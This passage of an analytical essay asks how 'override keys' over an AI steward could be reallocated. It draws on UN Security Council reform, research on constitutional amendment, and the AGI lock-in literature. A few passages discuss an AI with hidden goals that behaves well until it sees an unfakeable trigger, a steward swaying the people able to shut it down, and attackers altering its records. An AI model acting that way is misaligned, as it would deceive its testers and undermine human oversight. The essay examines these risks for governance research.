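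Russia took over the Soviet seat within days as the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership. Other former Soviet republics supported this, no member formally objected, and the UN never held a vote. Russia received the whole Soviet veto, although it had about half of the Soviet population. Ukraine and Belarus, which had been separate UN members since 1945, received no veto.

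These transfers were possible because a seat on the Council depends on whom the other members recognize. An override key might work without that recognition. If the government in Taiwan had held a cryptographic key, the Assembly could have declared Beijing the rightful holder, but Taiwan could still have used the key until someone changed the system to reject it.

Practice has also changed the veto. Read literally, Article 27 requires all five permanent members to vote in favor, so an abstention would block a decision. The Council has never consistently applied it that way, and it decided early on that only a vote against is a veto. Its records distinguish members that abstained from those that did not take part, according to a United Nations study of practice under Article 27. According to Rusk, the Soviet Union vetoed one of the five main resolutions on the Congo crisis of the early 1960s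 and abstained on another, which the Council adopted. In 1971, the International Court of Justice accepted the practice of not treating abstentions as vetoes. A permanent member can therefore abstain if it disagrees with a resolution but does not want to veto it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*

The interpretation that an abstention is not a veto has mattered more since the Council was enlarged, because the ten elected members can now make a binding decision by themselves if all five permanent members abstain. A decision requires nine votes. Before the enlargement it required seven, and there were only six elected members.

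The successions also changed how many people the permanent members represent. The following shares use rounded population estimates that exclude colonies. The 1945 figure is the least certain because China did not hold its first modern census until 1953.

| Date | Permanent members' share of world population |
|---|---|
| 1945 | about 40% |
| 1971, with Taiwan holding China's seat | about 15% |
| 1971, with Beijing holding it | about 37% |
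| 2026 | about 25% |

Including the British and French colonies, the five permanent members governed well over half of the world's population in 1945, although most people in those colonies had no say in what their rulers did at the UN. China now accounts for about two-thirds of the five members' combined population. Excluding colonies, the other four members' share of the world's population has fallen from about 17% to about 8%, but each still has the same veto.

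By this measure, the 1971 vote changed the Council more than any amendment has. It did nothing for states that had never had a permanent seat, such as India, which now has more people than China.

### The 2026 negotiations

India, Brazil, Germany and Japan, known as the G4, want more permanent and more elected seats on the Council, and each hopes to fill one of the new permanent seats. Governments have negotiated over the Council's future under a decision of September 2008. At its *107th Plenary meeting, 80th session* (2026), on July 28, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to continue the talks for another year. It had made eighteen earlier decisions on the talks, one for each year from 2008 to 2025.

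At that meeting Japan, speaking for the G4, counted 119 states that had explicitly supported expansion in both categories during the session. That is well over half of the 193 members but ten short of the 129 needed to adopt an amendment. The count also shows support only for the general idea, as these states have not voted on any text that settles who should get new permanent seats and whether those seats should carry a veto. In *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?* (2026), Yokota points out that states which agree on adding permanent seats may still disagree on both questions.

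There is no such text because governments disagree about when to write one. The G4 want to merge the existing proposals into a single model and then negotiate over its wording. Pakistan replied that members must first agree on all five groups of issues in the talks, and that nothing is agreed until everything is. China also asked members to keep to consensus. The Charter requires only two-thirds of the Assembly to adopt an amendment, so a consensus rule gives states with no veto in the Council a veto over the negotiations.

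The demand for new permanent seats is also harder to meet than the 1963 demand for more elected ones. States in a region can take turns holding an elected seat, but a new permanent seat would raise one state above its neighbors for good. India would rise above Pakistan, and Germany above Italy, which leads the group opposed to new permanent seats. The two diplomats who chair the talks have suggested a compromise, "fixed regional seats", whose holders would be elected. India called this an upgraded elected seat that fell short of what the majority wanted, while Pakistan objected that a state might hold one forever.

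In a statement on September 22, 2026, the G4's foreign ministers again called for a single model and negotiations over a text. According to Yokota, they said eighteen years of talks had largely failed to produce real reform.

### The review conference without a date

Some governments and campaigners want to revive the proposal discussed at San Francisco for a conference to review the Charter. Article 109 had promised the smaller states an easier vote on holding one, and they won that vote in 1955. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, recounts that the General Assembly decided in November that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", and the Security Council agreed in December. The Soviet Union voted against it but could not block the decision, because Article 109 required the votes of any seven Council members.

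Neither resolution set a date for the conference. The Assembly appointed a committee to propose one, on the understanding that the conference should meet in "auspicious international circumstances". *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026) describes how the committee reported from time to time, the Assembly agreed each time that the time was not right, and the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s. A United Nations list of resolutions shows that the Assembly dealt with one of these reports, without a vote, on the same day in 1963 that it voted to enlarge the Council.

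The conference therefore failed without anyone vetoing it. Delay was enough, because the existing Charter stayed in force if the review ended without agreement. A promise to review who holds the override keys could have the same weakness.

A special committee of the UN General Assembly took over some of the work on the Charter. The Assembly's *Report of the Special Committee on the Charter of the United Nations* traces the committee to proposals by Colombia and Romania, and to a temporary committee that the Assembly created in 1974. The Special Committee's task includes considering suggestions that might not require amending the Charter. It met most recently in February 2026.

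The present campaign began at a meeting of civil society groups in Nairobi in 2024. It became the Article 109 Coalition, which launched on September 22, 2025, with support from the Global Challenges Foundation. The foundation's announcement, *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025), lists changes a conference could consider, from deleting the Charter's references to "enemy states" of the Second World War to creating a UN parliamentary assembly and reforming the Security Council.

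The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa also called for a review conference in November 2024. Haner reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in 2025, and Romania in 2026. He counts 148 countries that called for some reform of the UN in September 2025. Calling a conference now takes 129 votes, since the easier procedure applied only to the tenth session, and it is unclear how many of the 148 would vote for one.

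Supporters acknowledge the main objection, that any of the five permanent members can refuse to ratify whatever a conference proposes. Ryan calls the prospects for amending the Charter bleak but thinks a conference would still be useful, because the other members would have a formal place to set out the changes they want and the five would have to respond in public. Bellion-Jourdan takes no position on whether a review is desirable, but suspects that too much attention to the veto helped defeat the attempts of the 1950s and 1960s. He recommends that states first agree on how they would negotiate.

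The 1965 enlargement gives Ryan's argument some support. Four of the five permanent members did not vote for it, and two of those, the Soviet Union and France, voted against it, yet all four ratified it within 21 months. Before the vote, Algeria's delegate had urged the great powers to abstain if they could not agree, because a public "no" would be awkward to reverse when circumstances changed.

But a recorded majority was only part of the pressure on the great powers to accept new elected seats. African and Asian states could also have taken over the existing ones if the great powers had refused, and the amendment left every veto intact. Campaigners against the veto have no comparable threat, since the Assembly doesn't elect the permanent members. A conference might well add more elected seats, which most members want and which would take little power from the five permanent members. To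 limit the veto, it would have to offer each of the five something worth more to them than the veto, or make refusing more damaging to them than it has been at any time since 1945.

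## How often do national constitutions redistribute power?

We can't tell from the UN Charter alone whether its amendment rule or something else kept it nearly unchanged. National constitutions offer hundreds of cases, with many different amendment rules. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) finds that the average democracy amends its constitution about once every four years, but the country experts Tsebelis surveyed considered most of these amendments minor.

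### How long constitutions last

Countries also replace whole constitutions. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) records 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. By the end of that period, countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% of constitutions were expected to last 50 years. Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), puts the typical lifespan at 19 years.

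Wars and coups shortened constitutions' lives, while ease of amendment lengthened them considerably. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and colleagues' explanation is that a president or prime minister who finds the constitution's limits inconvenient can change them and keep the rest of the document if amendment is easy, but is more likely to discard the whole document if amendment is hard.

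The 70% and 13% figures depend on how one measures ease of amendment. Elkins and colleagues estimated it by identifying which procedures went with frequent amendments in their own data, after controlling for other influences such as wars. This would be reasonable if procedures reliably affected how often countries amend their constitutions, but two of the three researchers later concluded that procedures do not have a reliable effect.

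### Does the amendment rule matter?

Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, examined every constitutional amendment in the 50 American states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He scored each amendment procedure for difficulty, and could predict amendment rates fairly closely from that score and the constitution's length in words. Constitutions that were longer or had easier procedures tended to be amended more often.

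Other researchers built their own indexes of amendment difficulty, which often disagree. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (Albert, 2022) compares several of them. Lutz ranked the US Constitution as the hardest to amend, while the political scientist Astrid Lorenz ranked Belgium's as the hardest of 39. Tsebelis's index places Belgium's among the long-lived constitutions with low rigidity.

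Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that only three pairs of indexes of amendment difficulty had a correlation above 0.5. They then tested the separate parts of each amendment rule, such as the threshold and the number of bodies that must approve, using data on up to 790 constitutions. They also included the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution, as a measure of "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. That rate predicted how often the country amended its current constitution. No part of the formal rule had a statistically significant effect, and higher thresholds were associated with slightly more amendments.

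Tsebelis replied with a new index for 94 democracies. It adds up the shares of votes needed in each elected body that must approve an amendment. A two-thirds vote in a single chamber scores 0.67, and a simple majority followed by a referendum scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Greece requires approval by three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, so it scores 1.10. A second chamber adds more to the score when its party composition differs more from the first chamber's.

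The scores range from 0.5 to 1.51, with an average of 0.88. By the same arithmetic, the two-thirds rule in the text of MacAskill's draft treaty would score 0.67. His summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. Adding that requirement would raise the score to 1.33, near the top of the range for democracies, though governments bargaining over a treaty may behave differently from legislators.

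In Tsebelis's data, countries whose constitutions are one standard deviation more rigid amend them a third of a standard deviation less often. Rigidity accounts for only about 11% of the variation between countries (the square of the coefficient, 0.335). It has a clearer effect on the range of outcomes. Countries with rigid constitutions consistently make few amendments, while those with flexible ones may make many or hardly any. This pattern is statistically stronger for amendments that experts rated as significant, although for some countries only one expert responded.

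The studies reach different answers partly because drafters tend to use one kind of protection in place of another, as Tsebelis's figures show.

| Bodies that must approve an amendment | Countries that also require a majority of two-thirds or more |
|---|---|
| One | 89% |
| Two | 63% |
| Three | 52% |

To amend its constitution, Bulgaria requires three-quarters of a single chamber, while Ireland requires simple majorities in three separate votes. Bulgaria therefore ranks as stricter on an index based on thresholds, but Ireland does on one that counts bodies. Researchers who test either feature without accounting for the other may find little effect on how often constitutions are amended, even when the procedure as a whole matters.

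Ginsburg and Melton also included dictatorships, whose rulers can ignore an amendment rule. The amendment rate under the previous constitution may reflect the previous rule as much as any culture. In a later chapter, *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, Tsebelis compared democracies' constitutions with the ones they had replaced and found that most countries had kept the same level of rigidity. If the rule stays the same, it could explain a steady amendment rate on its own.

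The chapter also tests Ginsburg and Melton's statistical method on invented data in which one feature of the rule had a true effect of 0.8. When Tsebelis included the previous amendment rate in the analysis, as they had, the estimated effect from 100 observations was 0.10. So the method can hide a rule's influence, though this test can't show that it did so in the real data.

Culture may still affect how often countries amend their constitutions, even if the earlier amendment rate is a poor measure of it. Tarabar and Young used surveys of national attitudes in 54 countries in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (2021). They found that countries that were more individualistic or more comfortable with uncertainty amended more often. Once the analysis included these attitudes, the earlier amendment rate no longer reliably predicted amendments.

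Politics can also change how hard a rule is to satisfy. The United States has required the same supermajorities since 1789, yet it adopted four amendments between 1913 and 1920. According to Albert, some members of Congress thought amendment had become too easy and proposed making it harder. The country has adopted none since 1992. In Britain, a simple majority in Parliament can change the constitution, but as Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) point out in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, politicians there restrain themselves.

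The evidence is compatible with the view that a strict rule makes major amendments rare, while a lenient rule allows them but does not cause them. An amendment rule for override keys could therefore be too strict to allow reallocation, but even the most lenient rule would not ensure that reallocation happens when it should.

### Taking power from a named holder

These studies do not classify amendments by who lost power. They count both a new right to a healthy environment and the abolition of a legislative chamber as amendments, though only the abolition resembles taking a key from a state. The closest parallels to such a key are clauses that guarantee power to particular states or peoples.

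Article V of the US Constitution guarantees the states equal votes in the Senate, where each has two. The article also protected two clauses on the slave trade and taxation from amendment, but only until 1808. The guarantee of equal votes has no end date, and no amendment has changed the states' equal representation.

In 1790 the largest state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, Delaware. By 2020, California had 69 times as many as Wyoming. *Updating Constitutional Rules* (Dixon 2011) cites research showing that federal spending favors small states, and that a state's share of spending rises with its voting power in Congress. In 1995, eight of the ten smallest states received more from the federal government than they paid in. A small state that gave up its equal vote would probably lose money as well as influence.

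Article V's special protection for equal suffrage in the Senate may matter less than it seems. At the 2020 census, 33 of the 50 states had fewer people than the average state, so all 33 would lose influence if Senate votes followed population. Because 13 states can block an ordinary amendment, those 33 would have more than enough votes to keep equal suffrage even without that protection.

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution, part of the Dayton peace agreement that ended a war in 1995, reserves power for ethnic groups. It created a three-member presidency. Voters in one of the country's two main regions elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in the other elect a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run for any of these positions. They challenged the rule, and in December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found it discriminatory.

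The judgment obliged Bosnia to change the rule, but the court could not rewrite the constitution, and as of 2025 Bosnia's parliament had not done so. An amendment must pass both houses. The upper house has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates, and each group can block a decision it considers destructive of its vital interests. The largest Croat party also wanted any reform to stop Bosniak voters from deciding who fills the Croat seat, which turned a dispute about excluded minorities into one about the balance between the three peoples.

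For years the European Union tried to supply an incentive by making progress on the judgment a condition of bringing a cooperation agreement into force, but it postponed the condition and let the agreement take effect in 2015. Bosnians who belong to none of the three peoples have even less leverage, because they made up less than 4% of the population at the 2013 census and have no reserved seats to bargain with.

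Albert notes that Bosnia's constitution also makes the country's membership of certain human rights agreements unamendable. An international court found the country's presidency discriminatory and in conflict with those commitments. But the presidency is also protected, and the ruling has not been enough to resolve the conflict.

### What moved holders to give way

Some holders of entrenched power have given it up. The British House of Lords surrendered its veto over most legislation in 1911, after the king promised the government that he would, if necessary, appoint hundreds of new members, enough to outvote the existing ones. The Lords accepted the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114 and kept the power to delay most bills for about two years. As with the elected seats on the UN Security Council, refusing would not have preserved the old distribution of power. But this kind of threat requires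 someone who can add seats without the holders' consent, and an allocation of override keys might deliberately rule that out.

American state legislatures chose US senators until 1913, when enough of them ratified the Seventeenth Amendment to give that power to voters. They had already partly lost it, because by 1912 as many as 29 states were using primaries or general elections to guide the choice. The amendment also needed the Senate's approval, and senators were under pressure because state legislatures were calling for a constitutional convention that Congress would not control.

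In Norway, existing voters gradually diluted their own power. At first, only property owners and civil servants could vote. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, count 316 amendments since 1814, made in 67 different years. About ten of these amendments concern the right to vote.

| Year | Who gained the vote |
|---|---|
| 1884 | Taxpayers |
| 1898 | Most men over 25 |
| 1907 | Women who paid taxes |
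| 1913 | Everyone over 25 |
| 1978 | Everyone over 18, after earlier reductions in the voting age |

Each extension of the vote gave a say in later amendments to people who might want further extensions. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model suggests that existing voters could have resisted the first extension for that reason. They may have found it easier to accept because they all shared the loss of power, whereas a state that loses a key bears the loss alone. Norway's procedure also requires an election between proposing an amendment and voting on it, so legislators who oppose a popular change must face the voters before they can reject it.

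In 1970, Belgium's Dutch-speaking majority accepted limits on its power in return for cultural and linguistic autonomy. Tsebelis describes the bargain in another chapter, *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*. French speakers gained equal representation in the cabinet, a way to stop bills that would harm them, and a rule that certain laws would need a special majority covering both language groups. The government had proposed reforms in 1962 but lost the necessary supermajority in the 1965 election. A crisis over the French-speaking part of the University of Leuven led to another election in 1968, and the government then spent two years assembling enough votes. The special majority requirement also makes later changes harder.

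In a trade like this, an override key holder that would lose votes might accept a guarantee on some other matter in return, such as protection for its computing infrastructure. A trade would be harder to find for a holder whose main interest is in keeping others from using the override at all.

Upper houses of parliament are another test, because some can veto bills passed by the lower house. Denmark and Sweden abolished theirs in the twentieth century, while those of Australia and Germany have lasted. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that countries are more likely to weaken or abolish such a veto if the institution holding it does not consistently have the same party makeup as the lower house. The vetoes that survive may be the ones that are seldom used, because they attract less opposition.

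Members of an institution sometimes vote against its interests. In 2016 a majority of Italian senators approved a plan by Prime Minister Matteo Renzi to sharply reduce the Senate's powers. Tsebelis notes that the plan would not have won a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so Renzi used an alternative procedure that required simple majorities in both houses and a referendum. Voters rejected the plan. Presumably many senators put their party, or their own prospects, ahead of the Senate. The official who casts a state's vote on an override key could have similarly mixed loyalties, which might allow a reallocation against the state's interests and would also make the official worth bribing.

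### What happens when amendment fails

Courts often change how a constitution works by interpreting it differently. This is easier with a broad standard, like a right to equal protection, than with a number, like two Senators per state. Dixon finds that the US Supreme Court almost always reads numerical rules literally, and that even scholars who favor flexible interpretation elsewhere tend to agree with it. In a separate comparative survey, Dixon reports that all eight of Australia's successful amendments changed basic rules of procedure or structure, and so did the South African amendments that altered or clarified constitutional rules. An allocation of keys consists mostly of such rules. A court could help decide who legitimately occupies a seat, but it is unlikely to read a 67% threshold as 60%.

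Legislators sometimes work around a constitutional voting threshold instead of amending it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents have avoided this by submitting many international agreements to both houses of Congress, where simple majorities are enough. This removes the veto that just over one-third of senators would otherwise have. Other workarounds have failed. Dixon recounts that the Supreme Court struck down state limits on how long members of Congress could serve and a law that let the president cancel individual spending items.

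A power can also fall out of use. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708. Canada's federal government can still strike down provincial laws, but last did so in 1943. Both powers still legally exist, so they stay unused only if each new holder also chooses not to use them. That could be a reasonable way to retire a veto if the other holders could respond when it was suddenly revived. It is less reassuring for an override key, since using the key once might be enough to dissolve the steward.

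Belgium's politicians made a temporary exception to the country's constitutional amendment rule. The parliament elected in 2010 could change a specified list of provisions without waiting for another election, but it still needed a two-thirds majority. This shortened the procedure without removing anyone's ability to block the change. The resulting reform transferred powers worth about €20 billion, according to work that Tsebelis cites.

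Replacing the whole constitution is the most drastic route. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 characteristics and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one before it, compared with 0.98 between the versions of a constitution before and after a year of amendments. Replacement therefore changes much more, but the changes often favor whoever is powerful at the time. In 1937, President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil declared the 1934 constitution void, which would have prevented his reelection. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela oversaw new constitutions in the 1990s that extended the presidential term, after opposition legislators blocked them from using the ordinary amendment process.

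The US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation in violation of their unanimity rule. Its drafters declared that it would take effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it. Rhode Island, whose veto had helped defeat earlier reforms, stayed out until May 1790 and joined only after the new Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. Rhode Island still had its legal veto under the Articles, but the officials, merchants and soldiers of the other states had begun to follow the new constitution.

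## What changes when an AI enforces the allocation?

Rhode Island's veto became worthless because officials and soldiers elsewhere stopped acting on it. If an AI steward did the work of those officials and soldiers and kept to its original rules, people might lose this way of escaping a bad allocation.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) use "lock-in" to mean, roughly, a sharp and lasting fall in the range of ways the future could go. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they argue that an institution with AGI could pursue any of a wide variety of goals for at least millions of years, even if the AI only matched human abilities. They argue that this is possible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

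### How an AI could keep rules in force

To preserve its rules, an institution must first keep an exact record of them, which computers do well. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others, and the system resets all copies to the majority value at the end of each year. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong at a given reset is about 1 in 3,400. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and with nine about 1 in 80 million. If the copies are on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

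A perfectly preserved text still needs interpreting. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about technologies they never saw. But founders could spend years discussing hard cases with an AI, then store the whole AI so that later generations could question it.

Error correction protects data from damage, but it doesn't stop an AI from changing as it learns. An AI that runs an institution for decades has to absorb new facts, and these might shift its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its AIs to a state it has already tested. AIs that learn a lot on the job could work under supervisors that learn less and must approve their work. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and have them compare their conclusions. If an argument kept destabilizing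 the copies, a cautious institution could stop its AIs from considering it, or even halt philosophy altogether. This might block arguments that the allocation of keys is unjust.

The institution also has to survive its enemies. Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers or officials joined a revolt or stood aside. AIs that shared the institution's goals would do neither, and if they also ran the power plants and factories, a general strike would achieve little. The institution could assign an AI to watch every person, though Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

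Constant surveillance would have been unaffordable when they wrote. They estimate that eight leading AI chips, which rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, could do at least roughly as much computing as a human brain. At that price, watching each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. A hundredfold fall in the price of computing would cut the cost to about 7% of that output. They cite historical price falls ranging from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade.

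MacAskill applies the argument to constitutions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, a dominant country trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The country then builds every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to defer to this AGI in disputes. As those systems learn, the country reloads the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

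Two rival countries could do the same with a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. A treaty that allocates override keys might be enforced this way without a world government.

MacAskill also argues that a government wouldn't need the whole apparatus at the start. It could secure itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even if each stage had only a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would last 10,230 years in total.

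### Where the argument could fail

Alignment is the premise most open to doubt. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AIs would not need to be smarter than people, and a dominant institution could ban competitors and spend as long as it liked on testing.

The easier version is not enough for a steward, because a steward is superintelligent and many of the proposed tests rely on testers at least as capable as the AI they are testing. To address this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest building stronger AIs in small steps and having several slightly weaker ones check each decision. Even then, an AI with hidden goals could behave well until it saw a signal that no tester could fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. AIs of human ability could still count votes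 and check signatures, but they could hardly force a superintelligent steward to respect the result.

If alignment fails, misaligned AI will probably rule, so this objection gives no reason to expect a bad allocation to correct itself.

The steward's goals may also drift. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of change. Majority voting among copies of the AI removes random errors, but not a mistake that every copy makes. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. For example, if the steward's idea of a state changed, an instruction to give each state one vote could have a different effect.

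The outside rivals that Finnveden and colleagues mainly worry about are alien civilizations, which they don't expect anyone to meet for billions of years. Hacking is a more pressing danger, and they call it their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need. If an attacker altered the official list of seats, the steward would use its whole enforcement apparatus to uphold the altered list, and error correction would preserve it.

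People might also decline to build such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues think it is possible that almost nobody would choose goals they could not later revise. MacAskill is less hopeful, because rulers throughout history have tried to entrench themselves and their ideas.

Much of the doubt concerns extremely long spans of time. The argument about override keys depends on a much shorter span, because an allocation that nobody can change for eighty years would outlast most of the people who agreed to it.

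### The routes that would close

An override makes the steward less like the fixed institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because people can correct or dissolve it. But Finnveden and colleagues also allow for an institution whose goals depend on certain people's decisions and are closed to every other influence. In a stewardship, those people would be the key holders. The steward could change whenever enough of them agreed, but the list of key holders could change only through the amendment rule.

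Human institutions have had other ways to change who holds power, and most of them relied on people who were free to depart from the written rules.

| Informal route | Earlier example | If a steward enforces the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and soldiers follow a new constitution | United States, 1788–90 | AI officials keep following the old one |
| Other members recognize a new holder | China's UN seat, 1971 | Works only if the rules make recognition decisive |
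| Practice changes what a rule means | Abstentions in the Security Council | The reloaded original can reject the new practice |
| A power falls out of use | Royal refusal of British laws | The power works again as soon as someone invokes it |

The difference is clearest for powers that have fallen into disuse. If a British monarch refused assent to a bill today, ministers and Parliament would almost certainly find a way around the refusal, and knowing this helps keep monarchs from trying. An AI steward instructed to enforce the written rule would treat the refusal as valid.

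Some reinterpretation might still be possible. The founders could tell their AI to preserve a rule's purpose instead of its wording, and the reloaded original might then approve a practice that departs from the text. But it would approve only what the founders would have accepted, and an allocation may need to change because the founders were wrong.

People who wanted more power for themselves, such as Vargas in Brazil, have also used the informal routes. A steward that closed these routes would stop people like him, but it would also stop reformers.

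The written amendment rule therefore matters more than it does in human constitutions. If it were too strict, it could freeze the allocation, because nobody could bypass it as the Philadelphia convention bypassed the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation. If it were too lax, two holders could vote to reduce a third's share to nothing, and the steward would enforce the result against any later resistance. The weak effects researchers found in national constitutions come partly from countries whose rulers could ignore the amendment rule, so they probably understate how much a rule would matter if nobody could ignore it.

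### Could a steward make revision easier?

A well-aligned steward might also remove some of the obstacles that keep human allocations from changing. It could draft the single negotiating text that UN members have failed to produce in eighteen years, write as many versions of it as they wanted, and forecast how each version would affect each holder.

An AI that enforces the allocation might be most valuable for making promises credible. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that parties who disagree could jointly design an AI that embodies their compromise and give that AI the means to enforce it. Founders who would otherwise refuse to admit new states, for fear that the newcomers would change the voting weights, could then accept a promise to leave the weights alone, because the AI would enforce it. Similarly, a government that sells part of its voting share could accept payment over thirty years,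 because it would no longer need those votes to pressure the buyer into paying.

Each enforceable promise adds a rule that later generations may be unable to change. The newcomers' promise would bind them even if their populations tripled. Promises with an end date would do less harm.

Better bargaining would not get a holder to give up its veto if it wants the veto for its own sake or values it more than anything the others can offer. A steward that drafts the options and forecasts their effects could also sway the people who choose among them, including those with the power to shut it down.

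### How would the steward know that a change is valid?

If the holders agree to change the allocation, the steward has to recognize the change as valid. This is usually simple, because the amendment rule specifies who must approve. It gets harder when the holders amend the amendment rule itself.

Alf Ross, a Danish jurist and logician, argued that a rule cannot authorize its own replacement. The philosopher Peter Suber reconstructs his reasoning in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book on the subject. Here it is for nine key holders who want to lower the threshold for amendments from six votes to five:

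1. An amendment is valid if and only if at least six holders approve it. (This is the existing rule.)
2. Six holders approve the following amendment: "From now on, an amendment is valid if and only if at least five holders approve it." (This is a fact.)
3. Therefore, an amendment is valid if and only if at least five holders approve it. (This is the new rule.)

An amendment with exactly five votes is invalid under line 1 but valid under line 3. Lines 1 and 2 are consistent, and a valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict one of them. If legal change has to be a valid deduction, the six holders have not changed the rule, and no larger number could. A steward that reasoned this way would obey the original amendment rule forever.

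The obvious reply is that the two rules apply at different times. Suber thinks this fails because the new rule gets its authority from the old one, and the two contradict each other as propositions even if they are never in force at the same time. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) defends a version of the reply, tracing the puzzle to basic logic, which cannot represent time, although time is essential to legal change.

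A programmer would probably specify when each threshold applies. The steward would store the current threshold, now six votes, and treat any amendment with at least that many votes as valid. A valid amendment could change the threshold from the next day, so six votes could lower it to five without contradiction.

However, the instruction to obey whatever number is currently stored never changes. This resembles Ross's own solution. Suber's *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* explains that Ross supposed every constitution rests on an unwritten and unchangeable rule to obey the existing authority until it names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. Suber finds this "comical and unscientific", since the only evidence for the rule is that Ross needed it. That objection has less force for a steward, because its designers could write the rule, though they would then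 have created a rule that no vote could amend.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued instead that law ultimately rests on acceptance. On his account, a new amendment rule is law if officials apply it and people go along with it, even if its derivation is logically flawed. The historical record favors Hart. Suber (1990) reports in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law* that 47 of the 50 US states have amended their own amendment clauses, and found no court that had struck down such a change.

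Hart's account is harder to apply to a steward. If AIs do most of the work that officials once did, their behavior makes up much of the practice that validity depends on. A steward that asked whether officials accepted the new rule would largely be asking about itself, so its designers would have to specify whose acceptance counts.

Hart also distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A "continuing" power can do anything except permanently limit itself, while a "self-embracing" power can do that too. Suppose all nine holders vote to make the allocation permanent. The vote binds all later keyholders if the nine have self-embracing power, but is void if their power is continuing.

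When people enforce the rules, the choice may matter little in the long run. Suber argues that rules declared unchangeable can still change, because law depends on what people accept, and that can change. An AI steward, however, might keep enforcing such a rule after people had stopped accepting it. Designers who want to keep the allocation open to amendment would therefore give the holders a continuing power to amend it, accepting that the bar on giving up that power would itself be permanent.

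### Two claimants to one seat

Suppose a general seizes the capital of one of the nine states, and the elected president escapes abroad. Both send votes to the steward in the state's name.

Under Ross's rule, the steward would recognize the president, because the state's constitution has not named the general as her successor. The rule gives a clear answer in a coup, but it doesn't help if two courts certify different winners of an election, or if the state splits in half and each half claims the seat.

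Under Hart's account, the steward would ask whom the country's officials and people accept. Judges have had to answer this question after coups, and *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* gives them the key role in recognizing a new constitutional order. It cites, for example, *State v Dosso* (1958), in which Pakistan's Supreme Court treated a successful coup as a source of new law. The court overruled that decision in 1972, after the military ruler of the day had lost power. Hart's remark about novel constitutional rulings, that "all that succeeds is success", fits both decisions uncomfortably well.

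A steward that recognized whoever succeeded in taking power would encourage coups, since whoever took the capital would eventually gain the key. It would also influence who succeeded, because the government it recognized would gain a say over much of the world's business and the other claimant would lose it.

The other eight holders could decide who holds the ninth seat, but the result might depend on who already holds it. Suppose the decision needs six of the nine votes, and five of the eight want to recognize the president. If she holds the seat, she casts the sixth vote and is confirmed. If the general holds it, he votes no, the proposal fails, and he keeps the seat. Each result is consistent with its own assumption about who holds the seat, so the steward cannot use the vote to find out who does.

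The rules could prevent this by excluding the disputed seat and requiring a majority of the other eight, so five votes would be enough to recognize the president. Someone would still have to decide whether the dispute was real, because a state that feared losing an override vote could sponsor a false claimant to suspend one of its opponents.

During the dispute, the steward could count the disputed vote differently depending on the decision. It could accept a temporary pause if either claimant's vote would be enough to pass it, and require both claimants' votes for anything hard to undo, such as dissolving the steward or amending the allocation. With five of the other holders in favor and the claimants divided, a pause would pass and an amendment would fail. A false claimant could help cause a pause but could not prevent one. Pauses would become easier to obtain, which could cause harm if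 hospitals and power grids depended on the steward. After the dispute, the steward would have to make sure that the loser's cryptographic secret no longer worked.

### Who may change an AI's rules today?

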